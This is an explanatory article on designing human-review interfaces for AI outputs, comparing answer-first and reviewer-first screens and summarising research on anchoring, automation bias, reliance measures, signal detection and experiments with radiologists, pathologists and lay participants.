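# Interface design for human review of AI outputs: when to show the reviewer the model's answer

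## What human review of AI outputs is, and what can be hidden from a reviewer

In human review of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced before anyone acts on it. For example, radiologists review AI readings of scans, and programmers review AI-generated code. Reviewers may be able to change the output, or only to approve it or send it back. The interface designer decides, sometimes without much thought, whether reviewers see the model's conclusion before they form their own view, after, or not at all.

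*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested two versions of a screen for reviewing X-rays of dogs' chests and abdomens with a model's help. The participants were 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. For each of 33 possible findings, the radiologist sets a slider for how likely it is, marks it present or absent, and says whether she would want a colleague's second opinion. The model also estimates the likelihood of each finding, and a red triangle appears beside the name of any finding it puts at 60% or higher.

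The answer-first screen shows the triangles and percentages as soon as the image opens. The radiologist may still look carefully at the whole image, but she already knows where the model found something. The reviewer-first screen opens the same image without them. She enters all her provisional judgments, then clicks a button in the top right corner. The model's triangles and percentages then appear, and she can revise what she wrote.

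Even the reviewer-first screen contained a suggestion, because every slider started at 0% and every button at "no". A radiologist who touched nothing had therefore recorded a clean scan. That default was sensible, since only about 7% of the findings were present.

Researchers have not settled on names for the two designs. Fogliato and colleagues call them one-step and two-step workflows, while *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls them AI-first and human-first.

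### What a screen can hold back

A model answer is a verdict, label, score or recommendation on a case that the reviewer could also judge without it, so the designer can choose whether to show it. For example, a dog's X-ray exists whether or not a model has looked at it, and a reviewer can read it without seeing the model's answer. When the model has instead produced a draft, a program, a plan or a proposed action, the designer can't hide that work because it is what the reviewer has to review.

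Some outputs are close to the border between model answers and produced work. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose how much fluid and how much vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give a patient, with and without advice from an AI system. Although the advice resembles a plan, it counts as a model answer because someone with the patient's data can choose a treatment without it. If the model instead wrote the full set of orders for a doctor to approve, the doctor would be reviewing produced work. One system can produce both kinds of output at once, such as a drafted referral letter, which the reviewer has to see, and the risk score behind the referral, which can be shown later.

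A designer can show the parts of "the model's answer" separately. These include the verdict (the red triangle), the confidence (the percentage), the reasoning offered for the verdict, and the evidence, such as source passages or similar past cases that the model found. The percentage may not be calibrated, meaning that it may not match how often the model is right, and Fogliato and colleagues warned their radiologists about this. A designer can also show or hide other reviewers' verdicts. The reference answers for the X-rays came from 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled each image independently, and a screen could have shown or hidden those labels.

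Each of these can appear from the start, after the reviewer makes a provisional judgment, or only when the reviewer asks. It can also stay hidden throughout, in which case someone else compares the reviewer's verdict with the model's and settles any disagreement, a step known as adjudication.

The answer-first design is the most common in published experiments. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviewed 105 studies from 2013 to mid-2023 and found 131 distinct sequences of interaction. The model's answer came first in 67 and followed the person's own judgment in 28. People had to request something from the system in 25, and in 16 the model supplied only related information, such as a risk category, that the person had to interpret. (The categories overlap.) Those studies predate most work on large language models, but *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) still lists answer-first,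 reviewer-first and on-request assistance as the usual modes in clinical studies. In the 2025 review, the answer came with supporting information, such as an explanation or an uncertainty value, in 81% of the answer-first sequences and 68% of the reviewer-first ones, so what experimenters call "the AI's advice" is usually more than the answer alone.

### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from combining two questions, whether the model was right and whether the reviewer accepted its advice. The percentages below come from one experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), in which the model was right on 75% of trials. The paper gives the two percentages for rejected advice, and the other two were calculated by subtraction.

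| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model answer right** | Correct acceptance (54.2%) | Under-reliance (20.8%) |
| **Model answer wrong** | Over-reliance (15.3%) | Correct rejection (9.7%) |

Over-reliance is accepting a model answer that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring one that is right. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. The same group of reviewers can make both errors. The participants accepted 61% of the wrong answers they saw, and about two thirds of their rejections were of correct answers. They accepted 72% of the right answers, only 11 points more than the wrong ones, so they were poor at telling the two apart.

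They also did worse than the model. Adding the two good cells gives at most 64% correct decisions, whereas accepting everything would have given 75%. The usual hope behind review is complementarity, where a person and a model together do better than either does alone, and this experiment fell well short of it. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) call this synergy in *Addressing the Synergy Gap* and describe it as uncommon, although AI assistance tends to improve on what people achieve unaided. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "augmentation" for the lower standard, where assistance improves the human's decisions, and reserves "complementarity" for doing better than both the human and the model.

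Improving one of the four cells can also worsen another. Between the first and last conditions of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, correct acceptance rose from 50.8% to 58.0% of trials, but over-reliance also rose, from 14.1% to 16.1%, because participants accepted more of the model's answers overall. Accepting more helps overall when the model is right three times in four, but it would not with a worse model.

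The table records outcomes but not their causes. Two commonly proposed causes are anchoring and automation bias. Anchoring is the influence of an early value or answer on later judgment; for example, a radiologist who would have set her slider at 30% sets it at 50% because the model's figure was 80%. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and neglect evidence against it. A reviewer-first screen is meant to reduce anchoring by showing the model's figure only after the reviewer has made a provisional judgment. Consistent with this, Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who committed first agreed with the model less often, whether it was right or wrong. The screen should do less for a reviewer who will defer to the model as soon as the button reveals its answer.

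There are some problems with the table itself. Suppose the reviewer and the model independently reach the same wrong answer. The table files this under over-reliance, although the reviewer may not have relied on anything. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids the problem by defining reliance only over disagreements:

γ = Pr[ a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H ]

Here a is the final decision, y^AI is the AI's recommendation and y^H is the human's, so γ is the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation when the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses an even stricter definition, counting over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to the model's wrong one.

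Both definitions require the reviewer to make a judgment before seeing the advice. An answer-first screen never collects that judgment, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer deferred to the model or actually agreed with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 20 used a sequential procedure and 20 used novices as participants. Much of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore concerns non-experts making decisions in stages, which is not how most professionals use these systems.

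Acceptance can also be partial. The sepsis study laid the treatments out on a grid, and in one comparison participants who received poor advice tended to choose a treatment one square away from the AI's plan, which helped preserve the quality of their decisions. A two-column table cannot record that kind of choice. Calling an answer "right" also requires an answer key. For the X-rays, the key was whatever at least half of the radiologists had marked, on images picked partly because the experts disagreed about them. Generated work such as a program often has no key, since it can be fine in nine places and dangerous in a tenth. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the terms "desirable" and "undesirable" advice instead, which fit language-model output better, but someone still has to decide what is desirable.

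### What the reviewer is there for

A hospital, a court and a benefits agency may all say that a human reviews the output but mean quite different things. Four purposes of review cover most cases. The examples here all come from *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article about giving people a role in algorithmic decisions.

A reviewer may be there to contribute expertise. For example, a system that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available if needed, while the physician knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse them. Review fails if her knowledge doesn't affect the decision, or if she overrides a sound estimate with a worse guess.

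Discretion is the authority to decide what should happen in a particular case. Judges use it when they depart from sentencing guidelines because of mitigating factors the guidelines leave out. There is no correct answer to check the decision against, so a judge fails either by imposing the guideline sentence without considering whether to depart from it, or by departing so freely that similar cases get different sentences.

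Michigan's unemployment agency shows why people want an independent check on automated decisions. Its automated system, MIDAS, accused people of fraud and began to garnish their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of the accusations a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of review, and 44% is still a dismal error rate. Review fails as a check when the reviewer repeats the model's mistakes, because the reviewer's agreement then carries no information.

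The last purpose is to make someone legally responsible for the decision. A physician who uses software that only offers recommendations keeps the final say and therefore the liability. Crootof and colleagues think this can be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to decide. Without those, the physician becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not affect.

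Good scores in the two-by-two table do not rule out any of these failures. If a model is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who approves every output without reading it will also be right 99 times in 100.

Crootof and colleagues themselves distinguish nine roles, the first of which has three varieties. The right-hand column below matches them to the four purposes.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Nearest purpose |
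|---|---|---|
| Corrective: error | Catch outputs that are factually wrong | Independent check; expertise if catching them takes special knowledge |
| Corrective: situational | Adapt a general result to the case at hand | Expertise or discretion |
| Corrective: bias | Counteract systematic unfairness | Independent check, loosely |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Independent check, loosely |
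| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Discretion or legal responsibility |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Discretion, loosely |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Legal responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something | None |
| Friction | Slow the process down | None |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | None |

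Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely say which of these roles they want a human to fill. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap" ("Men Are Better At", "Machines Are Better At"), in which policymakers assume that combining people and machines yields the best of both because each is good at different things. But the roles have different requirements. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions needs insight into how the machine reached them, but not the power to alter them. A liability sponge needs only to be present. A rule that only requires human review doesn't specify the role, so the reviewer may well be given the powers or information for the wrong one.

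The examples of such people failing are better evidence of how they fail than of how often. In sixteen known instances, Tesla's driver-assistance software switched itself off less than a second before impact. In 2017, the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. Ten sailors died in the collision that followed, and the Navy charged him with homicide. These examples involve people steering vehicles, and they were picked because things went badly.

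Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to desk review in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. They gave groups of domain experts 20 minutes to check 82 AI-graded test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. One of the main things participants asked for was a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities. The study shows that reviewers want this clarity, but it does not show that clarity helps them catch more errors, because it had only four groups of three people and no comparison group with a defined role. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of Marsh McLennan make a similar argument from their experience in practice, in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They argue that an organisation should decide the purpose of a review before choosing the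 reviewer, since checking accuracy requires someone who knows the subject and checking legal compliance requires someone who knows the rules.

Roles and purposes match least well in a few places that matter for design. Situational correction covers both the physician with the transfusion problem, who has a fact the model lacks, and the judge with the guidelines, who has an authority that more data would not give the model. Bias correction counts as a check, but a reviewer who sees one case at a time can hardly notice a skewed error rate. The four roles with no matching purpose are still reasons to keep people in a process, but what the screen shows scarcely matters for three of them. It does matter for the fourth, friction, because making reviewers commit to an answer before seeing the model's slows the process down.

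People also hold several roles at once. The physician who knows about the transfusions is usually the one who signs, and if the hospital relies on her to catch the model's errors, she is an independent check as well. She needs to see the model's reasoning to explain the decision to her patient, but to serve as a check she needs to make up her mind before she reads it.

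## How seeing the model's answer changes the reviewer's judgment

Suppose a pathologist has to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. She would have said 30% on her own, but she says 40% when a model's estimate of 50% is already on the screen. The model's estimate could have caused this change in at least four ways.

One possible explanation is anchoring, where the model's number pulls her estimate toward it. If so, she would have gone even higher had the screen shown 70%, despite looking at the same cells for the same length of time.

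She may instead have searched less widely. If the model outlines the cells it counted, she may check those and skim the rest. Her mistakes should then cluster where the model found nothing. Automation researchers use "omission error" for a problem that someone misses because the system didn't flag it, and "commission error" for a mistake that comes from following wrong output. Searching less widely should mostly cause omission errors, and an eye tracker would show where she failed to look.

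Alternatively, the reviewer may have put in less work because a plausible answer was already there. If so, she would spend less time on each case and look less carefully at the whole image, including the parts the model outlined. Paying her for accuracy should reverse both effects.

The last possibility, a shifted threshold, matters most for yes-or-no decisions. Say she must decide whether a sample contains enough tumour for a genetic test. After seeing the model's "yes", she may accept weaker evidence than usual, even if she reads the image as well as ever. She will then approve more of the samples that contain enough tumour, but also more that don't.

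Several of these effects can happen at once. A pathologist in a hurry may look at less of the image and also rely more on the model's number. The effects are still worth separating because they have different remedies. Hiding the number until she has committed to her own answer removes the anchor, but outlined cells can narrow her search whether or not the number is shown.

### How far an answer moves someone

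The usual measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

For the pathologist, the weight is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the model's answer. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the answer, and a weight of 1 would mean that she adopted it. The weight would be negative if she moved away from the answer and above 1 if she moved past it.

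Like the stricter definitions of reliance, the formula needs a provisional judgment. If the model's 50% was on the screen from the start, the only other number on record is her final estimate of 40%. Her weight would be 0.67 if she would have started at 20%, 0.5 if at 30%, and 0 if she would have said 40% anyway. An answer-first experiment can only compare her group's average with that of people who worked without the model. Asking for her estimate before showing the model's answer supplies the missing number, although writing it down may change how she treats the advice.

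The weight is also unreliable when the initial estimate is close to the advice. If a reviewer starts at 48%, sees advice of 50% and ends at 53%, her weight is 2.5. If she starts at exactly 50%, the formula divides by zero. Researchers often clip the values to between 0 and 1, which hides both overshooting and movement away from the advice.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave this tumour-cell task to 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, judged them again with a real model's estimates on screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

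The researchers used a version of the weight that always falls between 0 and 1, and it averaged 0.51. A regression gave a similar result, with coefficients of 0.55 for the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 for the model's. The countdown raised the model's coefficient from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the model somewhat less.

Seeing the model's answer reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results look worse around 25%, the share of tumour cells that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments, an expert crossed that line to agree with the model's answer, and 38 of those switches went from right to wrong while 29 went from wrong to right. Harmful switches were no more common with the countdown (19 with it and 19 without), but the estimates in those cases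 were further from the truth (off by 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without).

Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of 7%. But the 560 include all the cases in which the model was right or the expert was already wrong, where this error was impossible. The rate among the remaining cases must be higher.

The weight of about 0.5, on the other hand, may overstate the model's influence. Experts rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, and no group repeated the task without the model. Suppose the true figure is 45%, the model's estimate is 46%, and an expert who first said 30% ignores the model and reassesses the case. Her second estimate may well be closer to 45%, which would make her seem to have moved towards the model. The researchers' version of the weight also ignores direction, which can inflate it further. An expert who went from 30% to 20% when the model's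 estimate was 50% has an ordinary weight of −0.5, but their version gives her 0.25. Hurried estimates are probably noisier too, which could explain part of the rise in the weight under the countdown.

### How far a reviewer should move

Even a true weight of 0.5 would not show that the experts were biased. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best way to combine them is to take the average, which means a weight of 0.5. A more accurate model deserves more:

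best weight = (reviewer's error)² / [(reviewer's error)² + (model's error)²]

If the reviewer is typically off by 15 points and the model by 10, and neither leans high or low, the best estimate is about 69% (225/325) of the way from the reviewer's answer to the model's. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite suggests that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so reviewers may more often move too little than too much.

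The pathologists also seem to have had some sense of when to trust the model. The coefficient on the model's estimate was 0.74 when that estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Simply looking at the image again would produce some of that gap. But the pathologists gave the model's estimate some weight even when their own first estimate had been better.

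It is harder to say how far a reviewer should move towards the model's answer when she doesn't know how reliable the model is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave a probability, saw the recommendation "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. In 98.1% of 60,252 pairs of answers, the second answer either moved towards the recommendation or stayed the same.

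This is roughly what sensible people would do, although it looks like deference. Under Bayes' rule, a recommendation should shift someone's odds according to how much more often the model gives it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a person is over 21, then sees "More likely Over 21". If the model gives this answer for 80% of people over 21 and 20% of people under 21, she should rise to 63%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, she should rise only to 39%. A reviewer who ends at 40% has moved far too little in the first case and about the right amount in the second. If nobody has told her which model she is using, her estimate can't be checked against a single correct answer.

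The size of the revisions is stranger than their direction, because people moved most when the recommendation contradicted a belief they were nearly certain of. Under the simple form of Bayes' rule, the more reliable model should move someone who starts at 2% to only about 8%, but someone who starts at 50% to 80%. Kovach and colleagues saw the same pattern among participants they had told about the model's accuracy. One possible explanation is that people who set a slider at 2% are often less certain than that.

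Researchers can check whether people change their answers enough after seeing the model's if they know the right answers and how often the model gives them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People and models disagreed in about a third of cases. People switched to the model's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the model was wrong.

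In a typical hundred cases, this means about 21 disagreements in which the model is right and 13 in which it is wrong. People would get 17 or 18 of those 34 right, about 7 by switching to the model's answer and 10 by keeping their own. They would get 21 right by always siding with the model, so they would have done better if it had influenced them more. Kovach and colleagues describe an earlier study in which radiologists also gave AI advice too little weight.

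### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If those people had simply switched to the model's answer more often, they would also have accepted more wrong answers. Ideally, they would have switched more often only when the model was right. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones and a general readiness to accept the model's answers.

Suppose a reviewer checks each model answer against the case and finds it more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong ones look better than some right ones. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong answer on this scale. She accepts every answer above a certain threshold, which is her criterion, c. A low criterion is called liberal and a high one conservative, standard terms that *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure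 for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) also uses.

Nobody can observe how convincing an answer felt, but researchers can work out both quantities from what the reviewer accepts. Let H be the share of right answers she accepts (hits) and F the share of wrong answers she accepts (false alarms). Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is 1 and z(16%) is −1.

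Suppose a reviewer checks 100 model answers, half of them wrong, on each of two screens. The way the second screen presents the answers makes her more willing to accept them.

| | First screen | Second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 25 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 67 | 67 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

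The reviewer agrees with the model 67 times on the second screen, compared with 33 on the first. Her accuracy and her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones are the same on both screens, but she lets through three times as many errors on the second. An evaluator who measured only accuracy would find no difference between the screens.

The lower bar for accepting an answer is sometimes justified. If the model were right 90 times in 100, the same two criteria would give about 53 correct decisions on the first screen and 81 on the second. With a model that accurate, the reviewer should be more willing to accept its answers, unless missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

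Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a smaller shift of this kind. They asked 290 members of the public in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, shown alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

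All three recommendation groups had a lower criterion for saying that the theme was present than the control group, whose criterion was about 1.16, which is quite conservative. A plain recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group. The design had no significant effect on sensitivity or overall accuracy.

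In this experiment, a hit meant correctly saying that the theme was present, which is different from accepting a correct recommendation. Someone who agreed with the model that a theme was absent would count as more conservative. The results therefore do not measure agreement with the model directly, but they do show that recommendations can change how people judge evidence without making them noticeably better at the task. Each person did only 20 trials, so the experiment could have missed a modest change in sensitivity.

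Benk and Miller say experts are just as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in criterion. All the participants were laypeople, so this is weak evidence about professionals.

Berger and colleagues applied signal detection to the advice itself and concluded that people discriminate poorly between right and wrong advice and accept too little of it. Their rounded percentages (34% of right answers accepted and 20% of wrong ones) give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* accepted 72% of right answers and 61% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.30 and a c of about −0.43. The comparison is rough because Berger and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the other figures include cases where people may have reached the model's answer on their own. Still,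 both groups were bad at spotting wrong answers, even though the first was reluctant to accept the model's answers and the second was eager to.

### Effort, search and what comes first

Benk and Miller's timings suggest that recommendations also reduce effort. People with a plain recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without one. Some of the extra time must have gone into using the exploration tools, so the recommendation may have saved less than 20 seconds of thought. It also didn't clearly reduce accuracy, so the faster decisions might suit a busy organisation. However, the people who explored the evidence improved their sensitivity most between the training and test rounds, perhaps because they learned more from the work.

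There is less evidence that seeing the model's answer narrows the reviewer's search. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results. Some of those users may not have clicked because the summary had already answered their question.

In an experiment released in September 2026, Wang and colleagues studied the AI summaries that Amazon shows before its customer reviews. Such a summary plays the same role as a model's answer, because shoppers can also read the reviews and judge for themselves. The 278 participants were American consumers, not professional reviewers, and they judged four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as if buying for a friend. They rated each product three times, first after reading its description, then after reading either the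 AI summary or four user reviews, and finally after reading whichever they had not yet seen. The researchers edited real summaries so that each had a positive and a negative version.

A summary shown before the reviews moved people's attitude toward the summary's view by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 points when it was shown after them. The user reviews had about the same influence in either position.

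Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring. But someone who has already read the reviews has less to learn from a summary and good reason to discount one that contradicts them, whereas someone who has read only the summary can still learn a lot from the reviews. We also can't tell from the experiment whether the summaries made anyone's judgment worse, because there was no correct rating for a dog leash.

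The participants often did not realise how much the summaries had affected them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28%. If professional reviewers are similar, asking them whether the model swayed them won't reveal much.

### When the model's answer is a ranked list

Some models give a ranked list of possible answers, such as the five most likely diagnoses. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) works out mathematically when a person choosing from such a list does better than either the person or the algorithm alone.

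In their model there are n items, one of which is best. The algorithm ranks them all and shows the person its top k. She must choose one of those and can't go back to the others. Both she and the algorithm make random errors, which follow a standard formula known as the Mallows model:

P(π) ∝ exp(−φ · d(π\*, π))

P(π) is the chance of producing a particular ranking π, π\* is the true ranking, and d is the number of pairs of items that are in the wrong order in π. A higher φ means greater accuracy. With three items, someone with a φ of 1 gets the whole order right 48% of the time.

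To represent anchoring, Donahue and colleagues replace the person's d with a mixture:

(1 − w) · d(π\*, π) + w · d(πᵃ, π)

Here πᵃ is the algorithm's ranking and w is the strength of anchoring. When w is 0, the reviewer forms her ranking independently. When w is 1, she treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, and her own ranking varies randomly around it.

They prove that when a fully anchored person (w = 1) chooses from a shortlist of at least two items, the person and the algorithm together are less likely to pick the best item than the algorithm alone. This holds however accurate the person and the algorithm are, and however long the shortlist is.

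A fully anchored person, who has no information of her own to add, can do worse choosing from a shortlist of two than copying the algorithm's top choice. Suppose the algorithm puts the best item first 60% of the time and second 25% of the time. If she takes the first item 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, regardless of which is better, she picks the best item in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53% of cases. Always taking the first item would give her the best one in 60%.

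Full anchoring is an extreme assumption, since it means that the person's own knowledge has no effect on the choice. At the other extreme, the person ranks the items independently. Donahue and colleagues prove that in this case, if the person is exactly as accurate as the algorithm and chooses from two items, the person and algorithm together do better than either alone. They also simulated intermediate levels of anchoring, with five items and equal accuracy. Working together could still be better if the anchoring was fairly weak or the shortlist was short. With stronger anchoring, the best shortlist could shrink to a single item, which leaves the decision to the algorithm.

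Even if the reviewer avoids anchoring, the pair can do worse than the algorithm alone when the algorithm is clearly better than the reviewer. When the algorithm shortlists two of three items, an independent reviewer with a φ of 1.3 (higher is more accurate) gains from working with an algorithm whose φ is 1. If those values are swapped, the pair does worse than the algorithm alone. These results apply most directly when the reviewer can't go beyond the shortlist, unlike a radiologist, who can still mark a finding on an X-ray that the model missed.

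## Experiments that compare answer-first with reviewer-first

If a model's answer sways reviewers because they see it early, hiding it until they have recorded a provisional judgment should change their final decisions. Researchers ran several tests of this between 2019 and 2024. The models they used are now old, and in some experiments the researchers made up the "AI" answers themselves. The results are still relevant because the aim was to find out what people do with an answer that may be wrong.

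### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues studied veterinary radiologists doing a version of their own job. Of the 24 they selected, 19 completed the task, 11 on the answer-first screen and 8 on the reviewer-first screen. The two groups had similar levels of experience. Everyone read the same 40 X-rays and judged 33 possible findings in each, so each radiologist made 1,320 judgments.

When the model flagged a finding, the answer-first radiologists marked it as present 71% of the time and the reviewer-first radiologists 65% of the time. The difference had a one-sided p-value of 0.07, which is below the researchers' chosen threshold of 0.1 but above the more usual 0.05. When the model did not flag a finding, the two groups marked it as present about equally often (7% and 8%).

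The 60% cut-off for the red triangle gives better evidence of anchoring. A finding at 58% and one at 62% should look much alike on the X-ray, but only the second has a triangle. Answer-first radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off and 48% of those just above it. For reviewer-first radiologists, the figures were 25% and 40%. In a regression that controlled for the model's confidence, the jump was 24 percentage points on the answer-first screen and 11 on the reviewer-first screen, a statistically significant difference.

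The triangles made the most difference for findings that were not urgent. Answer-first radiologists marked 76% of the flagged non-critical findings, compared with 65% in the other group. For critical findings, which need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists search so carefully for dangerous problems that a triangle adds little. Fogliato and colleagues decided to make this comparison after seeing their main results, so the pattern needs confirming.

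The eight reviewer-first radiologists rarely revised their judgments after seeing the model's answer, so the model had little effect on their final judgments. They changed 70 of 10,560 provisional judgments, which is about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the model. In 47 of the 70, they added a finding that the model had flagged. In another 18, they withdrew a finding that the model had not flagged.

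The order made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 91% for answer-first and 90% for reviewer-first, compared with 94% for the model alone. Answer-first radiologists agreed with each other slightly more (0.55 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this may be simply because they saw the same triangles.

Answer-first radiologists also seem to have taken disagreement with the model more seriously. When they marked a finding that the model had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% in the reviewer-first group. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. These estimates are rough, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion. But if the pattern is real, seeing the model's answer first can prompt reviewers to get help as well as tempt them to defer to the model.

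With only eight people in the reviewer-first group, one unusual radiologist could noticeably change the group's average. The answer key is also unreliable, because it came from a majority vote on images that radiologists disagreed about. Some of the model's "errors" may therefore be cases where the vote was close. The participants saw only one image of each dog, with no clinical history, and knew that their decisions would not affect the dogs' treatment.

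### Laypeople predicting, dieting and judging guilt

The other experiments used members of the public, which allowed much larger groups. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Of these, 1,156 estimated how likely criminal defendants were to be rearrested or miss their trial if released, and 732 estimated how likely borrowers were to default on a loan. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real cases and gave a probability for each.

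The researchers scored every prediction as follows:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect prediction scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75. The average scores were:

| | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Answer-first | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Reviewer-first, provisional judgment | 0.772 | 0.799 |
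| Reviewer-first, final judgment | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Participants did better with reviewer-first than with answer-first in both settings, by statistically significant but tiny margins. Green and Chen calculated that making the model about 1% better would have helped answer-first participants as much as switching them to reviewer-first.

Most of the benefit appeared before participants saw the model's prediction for the case in front of them. Their provisional judgments scored well above those of people who never saw the model, and nearly as well as the final answers of the answer-first group. In the defendant task, 0.022 of the total improvement of 0.032 came before participants saw the prediction. Green and Chen think that participants learned from the model's predictions on earlier cases. Answer-first participants saw the same kind of predictions, but learning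 from a prediction may be easier after committing to one's own. An experienced loan officer would presumably have less to learn than someone who started out no better than answering 50% every time.

Reviewer-first also reduced a racial disparity. Compared with the model's predictions, answer-first participants rated black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. With reviewer-first, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen report an even larger fall in a second measure, the difference between how much the model raised people's estimates for black defendants and for white defendants. But their baseline for reviewer-first was each person's own provisional estimate, while for the other designs it was the average estimate of people who had no model. The reviewer-first figure therefore excludes any bias already present in the provisional estimates.

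These scores don't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. Reviewer-first participants did not rely on the model more when its predictions were better, so nothing suggests that they had become better at spotting its mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues also mention an earlier crowdsourced experiment, by Fogliato and two others, that detected neither anchoring nor a difference in performance between the two orders.

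Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. They showed 199 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them. It was right 75% of the time, and its mistakes came from failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

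Some participants saw the suggestion straight away. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, meant to make people think before they accept an answer: a reviewer-first screen, a screen that gave the suggestion only on request, and a screen that made people wait 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three and reported their results together, so readers can't tell how much of the effect came from the reviewer-first screen.

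When the AI missed the main source of carbohydrates, 64% of answers in the answer-first designs repeated its mistake, compared with 48% in the forcing designs. On these questions, 8% of answers were correct with answer-first and 27% with forcing. People with no AI got 49% right, so the forcing designs recovered only about half of the accuracy lost with answer-first. Across all questions, the forcing designs did not improve accuracy, which was 56% with answer-first and 57% with forcing.

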